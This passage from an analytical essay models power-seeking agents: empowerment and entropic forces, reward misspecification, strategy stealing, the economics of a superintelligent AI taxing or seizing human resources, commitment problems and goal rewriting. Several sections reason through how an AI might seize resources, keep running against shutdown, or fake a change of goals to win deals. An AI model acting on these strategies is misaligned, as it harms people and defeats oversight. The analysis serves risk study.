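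Randomness in the results of an agent's actions reduces its empowerment. If the single exit jams half the time, the agent can always stay but can't be sure of leaving, and its empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.32. Poor senses also reduce empowerment. An agent that can push a box has higher empowerment near the box only if it can see the box, even though seeing it doesn't let the agent do anything new. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to improve its sensors as well as its tools.

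Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't depend on how good the options are. In the small graph with the Off state, the hub leads to three end states, so the agent has 1.58 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.75 at the hub. With 99 end states, it would have 6.63 bits and a POWER of 0.99. Because the average reward can't exceed 1, extra options soon add almost nothing to POWER, while empowerment keeps rising.

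### Diverse futures and knowledge

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a related measure from physics. A system can follow many different paths from its present state over some period, and the entropy of those paths is higher when there are more of them and their probabilities are similar. A causal entropic force pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy:

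*F* = *T* × ∇*S*.

*S* is the path entropy, ∇*S* is its slope in the direction of fastest increase, and *T* sets the strength of the push. In simulations, this force moved a particle to the middle of its box, and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. It also made a disc too big to enter a tube knock a smaller disc into the tube, which released a third disc that had been out of reach.

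Path entropy measures how varied an agent's possible futures are, while empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can affect which future happens. A trapdoor that drops an agent at random into one of eight rooms gives it 3 bits of path entropy but no empowerment, because its actions don't affect where it lands.

In *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, Kappen (2013) objected that the force is zero if the noise is the same everywhere, at least when time moves in discrete steps. Each step then adds the same amount to the path entropy wherever the system starts, so no state is better than any other. Wissner-Gross and Freer confined their systems to a bounded region, which makes some positions different from others. But if Kappen is right, the general principle doesn't explain the clever behaviour without such details.

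The goal of a knowledge-seeking agent is to learn how its world works. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), part of the appeal of these agents is that designers don't have to choose an arbitrary reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) points out that they can be identical to a standard learning agent except for their utility function.

One version seeks surprising observations, and another seeks information about which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts the first kind, which would watch someone toss a fair coin for ever because every toss is unpredictable. An agent that seeks information learns nothing from a coin it knows to be fair. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, the agent learns one bit from the first toss and then loses interest.

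A knowledge seeker has more in common with the paperclip maker than with an ability maximiser, because it uses up resources in experiments. If it starts with 10 bits of uncertainty about its world, it can't expect to gain more than 10 bits, so its utility has a ceiling. It can also share a discovery with a rival without losing it. Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment maximiser, by contrast, is perfectly satisfied to know little about its environment if its empowerment is high.

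### An agent that never spends

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not actual reward. This is the main difference between an ability maximiser and a paperclip maker.

Suppose each agent has one unit of steel, which doubles every year if the agent puts it into new factories, and the paperclip maker has to finish in ten years. Both agents reinvest everything and have 1,024 units after ten years. The paperclip maker then turns its whole stock into paperclips. The ability maximiser keeps its stock, because steel can become a paperclip, a spring or a bridge, while a paperclip has few uses.

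The ability maximiser will burn fuel to build a factory if the factory gives it more options than the fuel did, but it has no reason to use up resources on a final product.

Without a deadline, the paperclip maker's choice depends on growth and patience. If its stock grows by a fraction *g* each year, and a paperclip made next year is worth γ times as much to it as one made now, it does better to wait as long as

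γ × (1 + *g*) > 1.

With a γ of 0.95, it waits while its stock is growing by more than about 5.3% a year. If growth never slowed, it would keep waiting and never make a paperclip. In a finite universe growth has to slow eventually, but until then we couldn't tell the two agents apart by watching them.

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three ideas that people often conflate as "power". The first is control over resources that matter to humanity. The second is robustness, an agent's ability to still reach a fixed goal if something goes wrong, like a traveller who carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down. The third is being in a position to achieve many possible goals.

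They expect an advanced AI to seek robustness, but are much less sure that this would lead it to seize resources. In their example, a great mathematician would cross the street for an extra $10 million but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25%, partly because they are unsure whether its goal would require many resources. That doubt is weaker for an ability maximiser, because it has no separate pursuit, like mathematics, that gathering resources would interrupt.

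Even so, the ability such an agent seeks can have a maximum. In a maze with 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so its ability is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. It then has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem that Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Likewise, a sensor with 16 possible readings limits an agent to 4 bits, however many resources it owns. A designer could therefore make an ability maximiser that is easy to satisfy, provided that the agent couldn't replace the sensor or didn't count what a better one would let it perceive.

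### What it will risk

Suppose each unit in the test contest works like a switch with two settings. With *x* units the agent has 2ˣ combinations of settings, so its empowerment is log₂ 2ˣ = *x* bits. Its utility therefore rises linearly with *x*, and the agent, like an ordinary maximiser, won't accept less than 40 units.

Now suppose that each unit lets the agent reach only one more place. With *x* units it has 1 + *x* options, including staying where it is, and its empowerment is log₂(1 + *x*). It will accept 8 units, like the logarithmic agent in the last section. This agent wants the same thing as the first one in this section, but it has to choose between its tools instead of combining them.

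There are also cases in between. Salge and colleagues give a formula for an agent that acts through a noisy channel, for example by pushing something that also shakes at random. If its effort is *x* times as strong as the noise, it has ½ log₂(1 + *x*) bits, and the bits from separate channels add up. Suppose each unit buys effort as strong as the noise in one channel. If an agent spreads *x* units evenly over *k* such channels, it has (*k*/2) × log₂(1 + *x*/*k*) bits, and its least acceptable share solves

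(1 + *s*/*k*)² = 1 + 80/*k*.

| How ability grows | Measure | Least acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit doubles the options | Empowerment | 40 |
| The agent acts through 100 noisy channels | Empowerment | 34 |
| The agent acts through 10 noisy channels | Empowerment | 20 |
| The agent acts through one noisy channel | Empowerment | 8 |
| Each unit adds one option | Empowerment | 8 |
| Each unit adds one option | POWER | 1.9 |

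The last row assumes that each option's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent with 1 + *x* options then has a POWER of (1 + *x*)/(2 + *x*), which is close to its upper limit of 1 with a few dozen units. So if we know only that an AI wants power for its own sake, we can't tell whether it would fight for 40 units or settle for two.

### How ability maximisers treat each other

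These figures assume that the agent's rival doesn't interfere. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, each agent's actions are a source of noise for the others, which reduces their control over their own futures.

We can add this to the test contest. Take two agents that each have a single noisy channel, and suppose that a fraction *h* of each agent's effort leaks into the other's channel. An agent with *s* units then has

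½ log₂(1 + *s*/(1 + *h*(100 − *s*)))

bits. If it wins a fight, its rival has nothing left to interfere with, so fighting is worth the same as before. Its least acceptable share becomes 8(1 + 100*h*)/(1 + 8*h*).

| Share of the rival's effort that leaks | Least acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 |
| 1% | 15 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 20% | 65 |

Once more than about 10.5% leaks, no division satisfies both agents. They fight because peace would leave each with a rival that disrupts everything it tries to do. Unlike an agent that wants to be ahead, neither minds the other being rich. An ordinary maximiser can have a similar motive. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an agent that maximises utility will act to increase its own options and reduce its competitors'. But a paperclip maker does this only when it expects to get more paperclips as a result.

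Shah and colleagues tested their model on two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent could turn its own pendulum and acted to gain control over its angle, which is easiest to change from the upright position. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position together. Each then generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair, so the cooperation seems to have depended on neither being able to dominate.

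The other experiment used a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and had a built-in tendency to line up with their neighbours. When the agents followed only that tendency, the flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

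These agents can't negotiate, and each picks its next action as if the others were about to do nothing. The results therefore show how ability maximisers interfere with each other, but not whether they would make a deal if they could.

Earlier work also found both conflict and cooperation. Salge and colleagues describe studies by Philippe Capdepuy in which one agent could sometimes gain empowerment only at another's expense, while in other settings selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment. In one simulation, agents could sense only how crowded each direction was. They needed neighbours to perceive anything, but also needed room to move, and they formed elaborate structures that gave them both. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) reports that populations of agents that maximise path entropy also organise themselves into spatial patterns.

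Wissner-Gross and Freer put two discs in separate compartments, with a third disc out of reach. The two discs could bring it closer only by pulling on both ends of a string at the same time. Each followed its own causal entropic force, yet they lined up, pulled together and got the third disc, which gave both of them more possible futures. This was an easy case for cooperation because they didn't have to divide anything.

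The results change when an agent maximises another agent's ability. Shah and colleagues made the right-hand pendulum's agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment. The left-hand agent reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some where it had failed when both agents were selfish. In a flock of 100, they had 99 agents maximise the empowerment of one leader. The 99 lined up with each other, giving up much of their freedom of direction, and the leader moved against them.

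This kind of help isn't necessarily good for anyone else. In grid experiments by Yang and colleagues, assistants that maximised a user's empowerment often reduced a bystander's. The researchers also proved that the bystander must lose empowerment if the assistant's extra choices that help the user at the bystander's expense take away more empowerment than the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. The proof mostly just adds up the bystander's gains and losses.

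### How a means can become an end by accident

A designer might unintentionally produce an agent that never spends its resources. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a small error in the reward can produce such an agent.

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, *M*. An agent in the common state has only a small chance, *ε*, of reaching the means at each step, so it usually waits a long time. Once there, it can stay for any number of steps or go straight to the end, which sends it back to the common state.

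Suppose *M* is 100 and the average wait is 98 steps. A full round takes 100 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of *M*/20, which is 5 in this case, and gets everything else right:

| What the agent does | Reward per step with the mistake | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Stays at the means for ever | 5 | −1 |
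| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The agent stays at the means forever, and the result is worse than if it had done nothing. With a mistaken reward of *M*/20, this happens whenever the average wait is more than 19 steps. A larger prize *M* doesn't help, because the mistaken reward grows with it.

Such an error is dangerous when the agent can't return often to the states that are really valuable but can easily stay in one that is useful but unrewarding. Both may well be true in a factory. If the designers give the paperclip maker a little credit for steel in the warehouse, and each batch of paperclips uses up steel that takes months to replace, the agent may do best by keeping the warehouse full and making no paperclips.

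The error can also come from training. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and infers the reward from their preferences. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. People will probably prefer a clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, even if it never arrives. But the standard method assumes they care only about rewards within the clip, so it treats being near the treasure as rewarding in itself.

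Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose between single steps in this way and the data is unlimited, the method learns only how promising each state is. With the 98-step wait, the agent would then stay at the means whenever *M* was above about 1.01.

These proofs cover simple models, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. But something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI whose users want it to shut down. If it gets some credit for each step towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

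### Do agents that never spend win in the end?

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that agents driven by causal entropic forces compete to "consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources, and that this might help them survive. A stronger claim is that agents which put all their resources into improving themselves will outcompete all others, because an agent that also makes paperclips has less steel left for growth.

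Suppose the ability maximiser and the paperclip maker start with 50 units of resources each. The ability maximiser reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the paperclip maker uses some of its steel for paperclips and grows by 8%. The paperclip maker has 14% of the total after 100 years and 2.5% after 200.

But the paperclip maker can copy its rival. If it also reinvests everything, it still has half the total after 200 years, and can then make far more paperclips than if it had started making them at once. Paul Christiano called the general premise the strategy-stealing assumption. If one agent has a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, another agent with similar resources could use a similar one to gain a similar amount, and decide later what to do with it. Christiano was thinking of people competing with misaligned AIs. If people controlled 99% of the resources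 and could use them as effectively as the AIs, they could expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

If the assumption holds, competition eliminates impatient agents, whatever their final goals are. But the assumption has several exceptions. With growth at 10% a year, an agent with an annual discount factor (γ) below about 0.91 would rather make its paperclips now, even knowing it will fall behind. Other goals can't be postponed at all. An agent that cares about people alive today has to spend resources feeding them today, while an ability maximiser doesn't.

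Some agents could copy a strategy but wouldn't want to. An agent with scruples won't steal, and a cautious agent won't stake everything on a gamble. Suppose a bet triples an agent's stock 40% of the time and otherwise wipes it out. A risk-neutral agent takes the bet every time, because each bet increases its stock by 20% on average. Only about one such agent in 9,500 survives ten bets, but a survivor has 59,049 times what it started with. If enough agents gamble like this, the richest agent at the end will probably be a gambler.

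Size can also matter. If the first agent to reach 60 units can disarm everyone else, an agent with 10 units can't simply copy one with 50.

An agent that cares what its successors want will find it harder to copy a rival's self-improvement. The paperclip maker has to spend time and resources making sure that each improved version still values paperclips. An agent that values ability wherever it exists has less to check. The difficulty is greater for people, because they can keep up with a misaligned AI only if they have equally capable AIs that really work for them.

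The last exception comes when the paperclip maker finally starts turning its steel into paperclips. The ability maximiser would gain options by melting them down, and a paperclip maker that had converted its whole stock would have nothing left to defend them with. It therefore has to keep some steel for guards or reach an agreement that its rival will still honour after the conversion. A rival that wanted staples might have used up its own steel by then, but an ability maximiser will still have all of its stock.

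## A strong agent that lives off what others produce

In the test contest, the 100 units already exist and nobody makes more. But a staple maker with mines and smelters produces new metal every year. A much stronger paperclip maker might get more by taking part of that output each year than by seizing everything at once.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that is far more capable than any human, wants as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. People own zinc that the AI needs, and it can buy or steal it. Thompson weakens people's position in four steps and asks at each one whether the AI would still leave them anything.

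### People can punish theft

At first, governments can't prevent the AI from stealing, but they can take the zinc back and punish it, for example with fines or limits on its electricity. Only the order of the payoffs matters in this model, so the numbers here are just an illustration:

| What happens | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 2 | 2 |
| The AI steals it and people do nothing | 5 | −4 |
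| The AI steals it and people punish the theft | −3 | −1 |

If the AI stole the zinc, people would punish it, because they lose 1 if they punish the theft and 4 if they don't. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc and gets 2 rather than stealing it and getting −3. If punishing the AI left people with −6, they wouldn't punish the theft, and the AI would steal. A harsher penalty wouldn't deter the AI, because it wouldn't expect anyone to impose it.

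Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some small thefts, as they tolerate some ordinary crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, unless people punished small thefts to discourage later ones.

### People can leave

Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. If the local AI steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The AI can avoid this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people keep their production where it is.

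Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. With a yearly discount factor of γ, skimming is at least as good as stealing if

*T*/(1 − γ) ≥ *S* + γ*s*/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

When *S* is 50, *T* is 5 and *s* is 1, the AI skims if γ is at least 0.92. It never buys the zinc, because Thompson assumes that it gains more from even the reduced takings after people leave than from buying at the market price.

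People also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. The protection disappears if the AIs collude. People can take their skills and some machines with them, but not the ore or the land, and an AI that mainly wants these has little reason to mind if people leave.

### One AI rules alone

If people have nowhere to go, the AI may still hold back. Thompson bases this on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that an autocrat who expects to collect from the same people for years loses income by ruining them. The condition on γ is the same as before, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything, and expect to lose it again, produce little.

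Suppose an AI can seize everything, which yields 50 units once and nothing afterwards. If it doesn't, people produce 10 units a year and it takes half. At a discount factor of 0.95, this income is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, so the AI taxes them. At 0.8 it is worth 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25, so the AI seizes the 50. The two options are equally good at 0.9.

A tax of 50% could well be the most profitable for the AI. Suppose people would produce 20 units a year untaxed, and 20 × (1 − *t*) if the AI takes a fraction *t* of their output. The AI then collects 20*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest at *t* = 0.5, where it gets 5 units. A tax of 25% or 75% would bring in only 3.75. At the 50% rate, people keep 5 units a year instead of the 20 they would have had untaxed.

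Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat, and extends the argument to slavery. An AI that owned people would still give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output enough. But the same calculation gives it no reason to look after people who will never be able to work.

In Thompson's algebra, people are as well off under a single ruler as under competing ones if the AI is patient. Competition helps them when the AI is impatient, because they lose everything once and then escape to a milder ruler, instead of losing everything every year.

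### The AI has no stake in the future

In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it. But people move first and can choose to produce only what they need to live on. Thompson borrows this idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Suppose stealing people's bare necessities is worth 1 to the AI, ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 8, and buying zinc is worth 10. The zinc doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to pay now and wait for delivery. Let β be the AI's discount factor over that wait, so that the purchase is worth 10β. The AI pays in advance if β is at least 0.8. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

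Thompson considers this the worst of the four situations for humanity, yet people get the best payoff in the model if the AI pays in advance. They get less in the patient autocrat game only because Thompson gives them no moves there, so they can't withhold their output.

The arrangement could also break down. In Thompson's payoffs, the advance is worth the same to people whether or not they do the promised work. If the work is a heavy burden, they may do better to keep the advance and let the AI take what little they have, and an AI that expected this wouldn't give the advance. More importantly, the AI in this model can't force anyone to work. If it could do so with little effort, refusing to produce would give people little leverage.

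Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when the AI is short-sighted and people can neither credibly punish it nor leave.

### How patient would the AI be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building short-sighted AIs, which would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that is already powerful has more reason to grab everything immediately. The warning is sound for an AI that already has power, but a short-sighted AI may be less likely to spend years becoming powerful.

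A long life removes one reason for an agent to be impatient. But even an immortal agent could care mostly about this year's paperclips, because how much it values later ones is part of its utility function.

A patient agent will also act impatiently if it doesn't expect to stay in charge. Suppose the paperclip maker has a discount factor of 0.95, but each year there is a 10% chance that a rival will take over its territory. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which makes the yearly tax worth about 34 units, so it seizes the 50. Any yearly risk above about 5% has this effect. Rival AIs therefore give people somewhere to flee, but they also give each ruler a reason to seize what it can before a rival takes over.

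The type of goal also affects whether the agent taxes or seizes. An agent that needs 50 units for a single project can seize everything today or collect the same amount in ten yearly tax payments. It seizes everything unless it is perfectly patient. If the project needs 60 units, it does best to tax people for two years, then seize everything in the third.

### When the AI can replace people

Thompson's argument also requires that the AI's income after seizing everything be lower than what it would collect in tax, so *s* must be less than *T*. If the AI can use people's land and energy to make more than 5 units a year by itself, this condition fails, and people won't be protected however patient the AI is.

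Suppose the AI can seize everything and build machines that produce 10 units a year, starting the following year. The table shows the present value of each option:

| Discount factor | Tax people | Seize and build nothing | Seize and build machines for 20 units | Seize and build machines for 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 70 | −110 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 220 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 50 | 1,020 | 840 |

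If the machines take few resources to build, the AI replaces people at all three levels of patience. If they take many, it taxes people only when its discount factor is between 0.9 and about 0.97. A less patient AI seizes the stock and builds nothing, while a more patient one builds the machines because it will have their output for so long. So patience can harm people when machines can replace them, even though it protects them when nothing can.

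The machines don't have to be as productive as people. At a discount factor of 0.95, free machines that made only 2.7 units a year would be enough, because the AI would also have the 50 units it seized. The machines don't have to be in the same place either. If the AI can invest those 50 units anywhere at a return above 10% a year, they will bring in more than the tax, for ever.

Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might be able to get it to stop by offering it something in return, but this would have to be something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take. It is hard to see what that would be if the AI were self-sufficient and much stronger than people.

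The argument for restraint therefore seems strongest while AIs still depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. An AI that expected this dependence to end could tax people until its machines could do that work, and then seize everything.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson thinks people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains depend on how much of one thing each party gives up to make another. A superintelligence might make zinc more efficiently than people do but get more value from using its computing power to design spacecraft.

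*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an online essay, gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

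The AI saves 10 joules by trading, but if it took the 10,000 joules the person used, it could make 500 videos. If a failed attempt to take the energy only ended the trade, the AI would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. The essay suggests that a chance of one in fifty thousand could be enough, but this leaves out the value of the lost trade. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people whose property is already safe, but it doesn't make their property any safer.

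The standard theory assumes that each side can refuse to trade and carry on alone. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, a dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still want each country to specialise in what it did relatively well. The two countries would produce more in total, but Portugal might get none of the gain. Horses could neither refuse to work for their owners nor live independently once cars replaced them. According to a reader's comment on that post, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959.

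Another reader pointed out that help can be worth less than nothing. If a toddler offers to cook dinner for free with $77 of ingredients, you should probably decline, because you may lose the ingredients and will have to supervise.

People could also become poor without any theft. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where computers can do all valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to reproduce a person's work. This limits pay but doesn't establish whether people could live on it. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) raises the possibility that they couldn't, and *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs nor pay above any particular level.

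Wages below subsistence would also undermine the rational autocrat's reason for restraint, because workers would leave the AI nothing to tax. If a worker needs 0.5 units a year to stay alive and a machine can do the same work for 0.2, using the worker instead of the machine leaves the AI 0.3 units a year worse off.

### An AI that can't trust its helpers

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason for an AI to show restraint even if people produce nothing it wants. Gans starts with a world in which the strong can take everything from the weak, and an AI can spend resources to become stronger. The AI keeps spending as long as the next person it could rob has more than it would have to spend to overpower them.

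For example, suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and becoming stronger than a fraction *y* of them uses up 40*y*² units. The AI's net gain, 100*y* − 40*y*², rises until *y* = 1, so it robs everyone and ends up with 60 units. If becoming stronger uses up 80*y*² units instead, the gain is highest at *y* = 0.625, so the AI stops there with about 31 units and the strongest 37.5% of people keep what they have.

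Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. If a paperclip maker switched on such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker and would have a goal other than making paperclips. It would take all the paperclip maker's resources, so the paperclip maker would make no paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore leaves the specialist off and gets its steel by voluntary trade, so people are no worse off than before. It will still use research AIs, because they can't take anything from it.

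The paperclip maker could try to build a specialist whose goal was to hand over everything it took. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power to do its job, so it would keep gathering more and resist being switched off. People face the same difficulty with the paperclip maker.

In Gans's model, the specialist is certain to betray the paperclip maker that builds it. If the specialist might be loyal, the decision to build it depends on the paperclip maker's attitude to risk. Suppose the paperclip maker gets 20 units from trade. A loyal specialist would raise this to 100, and a disloyal one would leave the paperclip maker with nothing.

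| Utility | Switches the specialist on if its chance of loyalty is above |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% |
| Square root | 45% |
| Logarithm, log(1 + *x*) | 66% |
| Capped at 10 units | Never |

Gans's restraint is therefore weakest in the straight-line agent, which is also the agent most willing to gamble on conquest.

Gans assumes that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower AIs specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't make those AIs share its goals. Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable and argues for a similar conclusion without them. Suppose that in training, a paperclip maker came to value bending metal, and its improved version comes to value casting it because casting is faster. The improved version makes more paperclips, but it competes with the original for metal. Even a perfect copy is a rival if the original and the copy each value only the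 metal they bend themselves. Salib expects many AIs to have goals like this, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself.

This restraint lasts only until the AI learns to give its successors the goals it wants. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to control their successors, so they would hold off on improving themselves until then. Thompson assumes that the superintelligence can already control its helpers, so Gans's reason for restraint doesn't apply to it. Gans also leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. An AI that could do so would again have reason to take everything it profitably could.

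According to VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a greater risk is that someone might build an AI with power as its goal. Such an AI would already be a dangerous specialist, so it wouldn't need to create one.

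## Agents that bind themselves or merge their goals

In the test contest, deals are binding. Suppose instead that either agent can tear up a division later and fight for the whole stock.

While the two stay equally strong, neither will give up a sure 50 units for a fight worth 40. But suppose the paperclip maker is building a factory that will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. A fight will then be worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 units to it, and it will refuse any division that gives it less. The staple maker can expect to keep at most 36 units if it waits, while fighting today is worth 40, so it does better to attack now.

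Each agent knows exactly how strong the other is and will be, and both would prefer a lasting 50–50 split to war. The obstacle is the commitment problem. The paperclip maker would readily promise such a split, but the staple maker can see that its rival will do better by breaking the promise once the factory is running.

### When growth leads to war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Here the amount the paperclip maker could expect to get by fighting rises by 64 − 40 = 24 units, which is more than the surplus of 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, so there is war. A rise in its chance of winning to 0.7 would not cause war, since it would need 56 units and could leave its rival 44.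 The same is true of any rise up to 0.75.

In Powell's model, the agents divide a new prize in every period, so the rising side can compensate the other in advance. Suppose a mine yields 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its output. The staple maker can get an average of 40 units a year by fighting, or accept this year's entire output and 36 units a year afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, fighting is worth 400 to it and peace up to 424, so the agents can settle. At 0.95 the figures are 800 and 784, so even all of this year's output is too little to prevent war. Patience makes war more likely here, whereas in Mancur Olson's argument about autocrats it protects taxpayers.

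A slower shift allows more transfers. If the paperclip maker's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year for three years, it can hand over three years' output. With a discount factor of 0.95, peace is then worth up to 903 to the staple maker.

The same mechanism explains some surprise attacks. If whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time, each agent can expect 56 units on average from striking first. Deterring both would take 112 units, so no division is safe unless both can promise not to strike. A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded is useful in the next dispute. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967.

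Powell describes a separate problem that arises even when power isn't shifting, because both sides have to keep guarding what they have. If each agent must spend 12 of its 50 units on guards for as long as its rival exists, it keeps only 38 and would do better to fight.

Powell argues from history that hidden information explains long wars poorly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually understand each other's strength. Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about his aims, and shortly before the war its foreign secretary wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him". These cases show that better information doesn't always bring peace, but they don't show that shifting power caused each war.

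Goldstein expects power shifts to be a serious problem between humans and AIs. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AIs might improve themselves. Humans would then be in the staple maker's position, with a reason to strike early. Goldstein recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, though somebody would have to enforce the cap. In the test contest, a cap that held the paperclip maker's chance of winning at 0.7 would benefit both agents, because the paperclip maker could expect at least 56 units in peace instead of 40 from an immediate war.

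### Making a promise hold

Suppose the paperclip maker promises its rival 45 units and keeps 55. Once it is stronger, it can gain 64 − 55 = 9 units by breaking the promise. Several arrangements would stop it:

- A binding promise, such as control software that the paperclip maker cannot change, removes the option of attacking.
- A hostage is something the staple maker holds and will destroy if its rival attacks. It must be worth more than 9 units to the paperclip maker, and preferably nothing to the staple maker, which might otherwise keep it.
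- An outside enforcer can fine the promise-breaker more than 9 units. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which costs less than a lawsuit but achieves little if the loser can go to court anyway.
- The staple maker can inspect its rival's goals and check that it dislikes breaking promises by more than 9 units' worth.

The paperclip maker could gain a lot from these arrangements, because its future strength makes its promise worthless today. It gets 55 units if its rival believes the promise and 40 if not. An agent that values only paperclips would fail the inspection, but it might be able to change its values.

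### Rewriting a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to protect their goals, because an agent judges any change by the goals it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, accept that reasoning but argue that an agent can sometimes serve its current goals by changing them. For example, if other agents will treat a paperclip maker better once it cares about something besides paperclips, the change may lead to more paperclips.

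In the test contest, the paperclip maker could make itself dislike breaking a promise as much as losing 10 units. It would then keep 55 units instead of fighting for 40, so the change is worthwhile by its original goal. Convincingly faking the change would be even better by that goal, since the agent could get the deal and break it later.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would account for most cases in which an agent rewrites its own utility function. The agent must expect the rewrite to lead to better results by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would not care how others treat it, so it would keep its goal.

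Miller and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which almost any level of intelligence and any goal are compatible in every environment. A cleverer agent would understand more game theory and rewrite itself differently, so its goals would depend on its intelligence. I think the argument counts more against the prediction that agents will preserve their goals than against Bostrom's thesis, because Bostrom claimed only that such combinations are possible in principle, and Miller and colleagues accept that each is possible in some environment.

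The ability to rewrite goals also affects agents that haven't used it. An agent might normally keep its word to protect its reputation, but it has less to lose by cheating if it can make itself trustworthy later. Others who know it could make itself honest will also wonder why it hasn't.

But complete honesty can leave an agent worse off. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An agent that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If an agent loses 10 when its castle is destroyed and 3 when its fields are raided, the honest agent loses 5 on average and an agent that everyone knows might lie loses 3.

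### Goals as bargaining tactics

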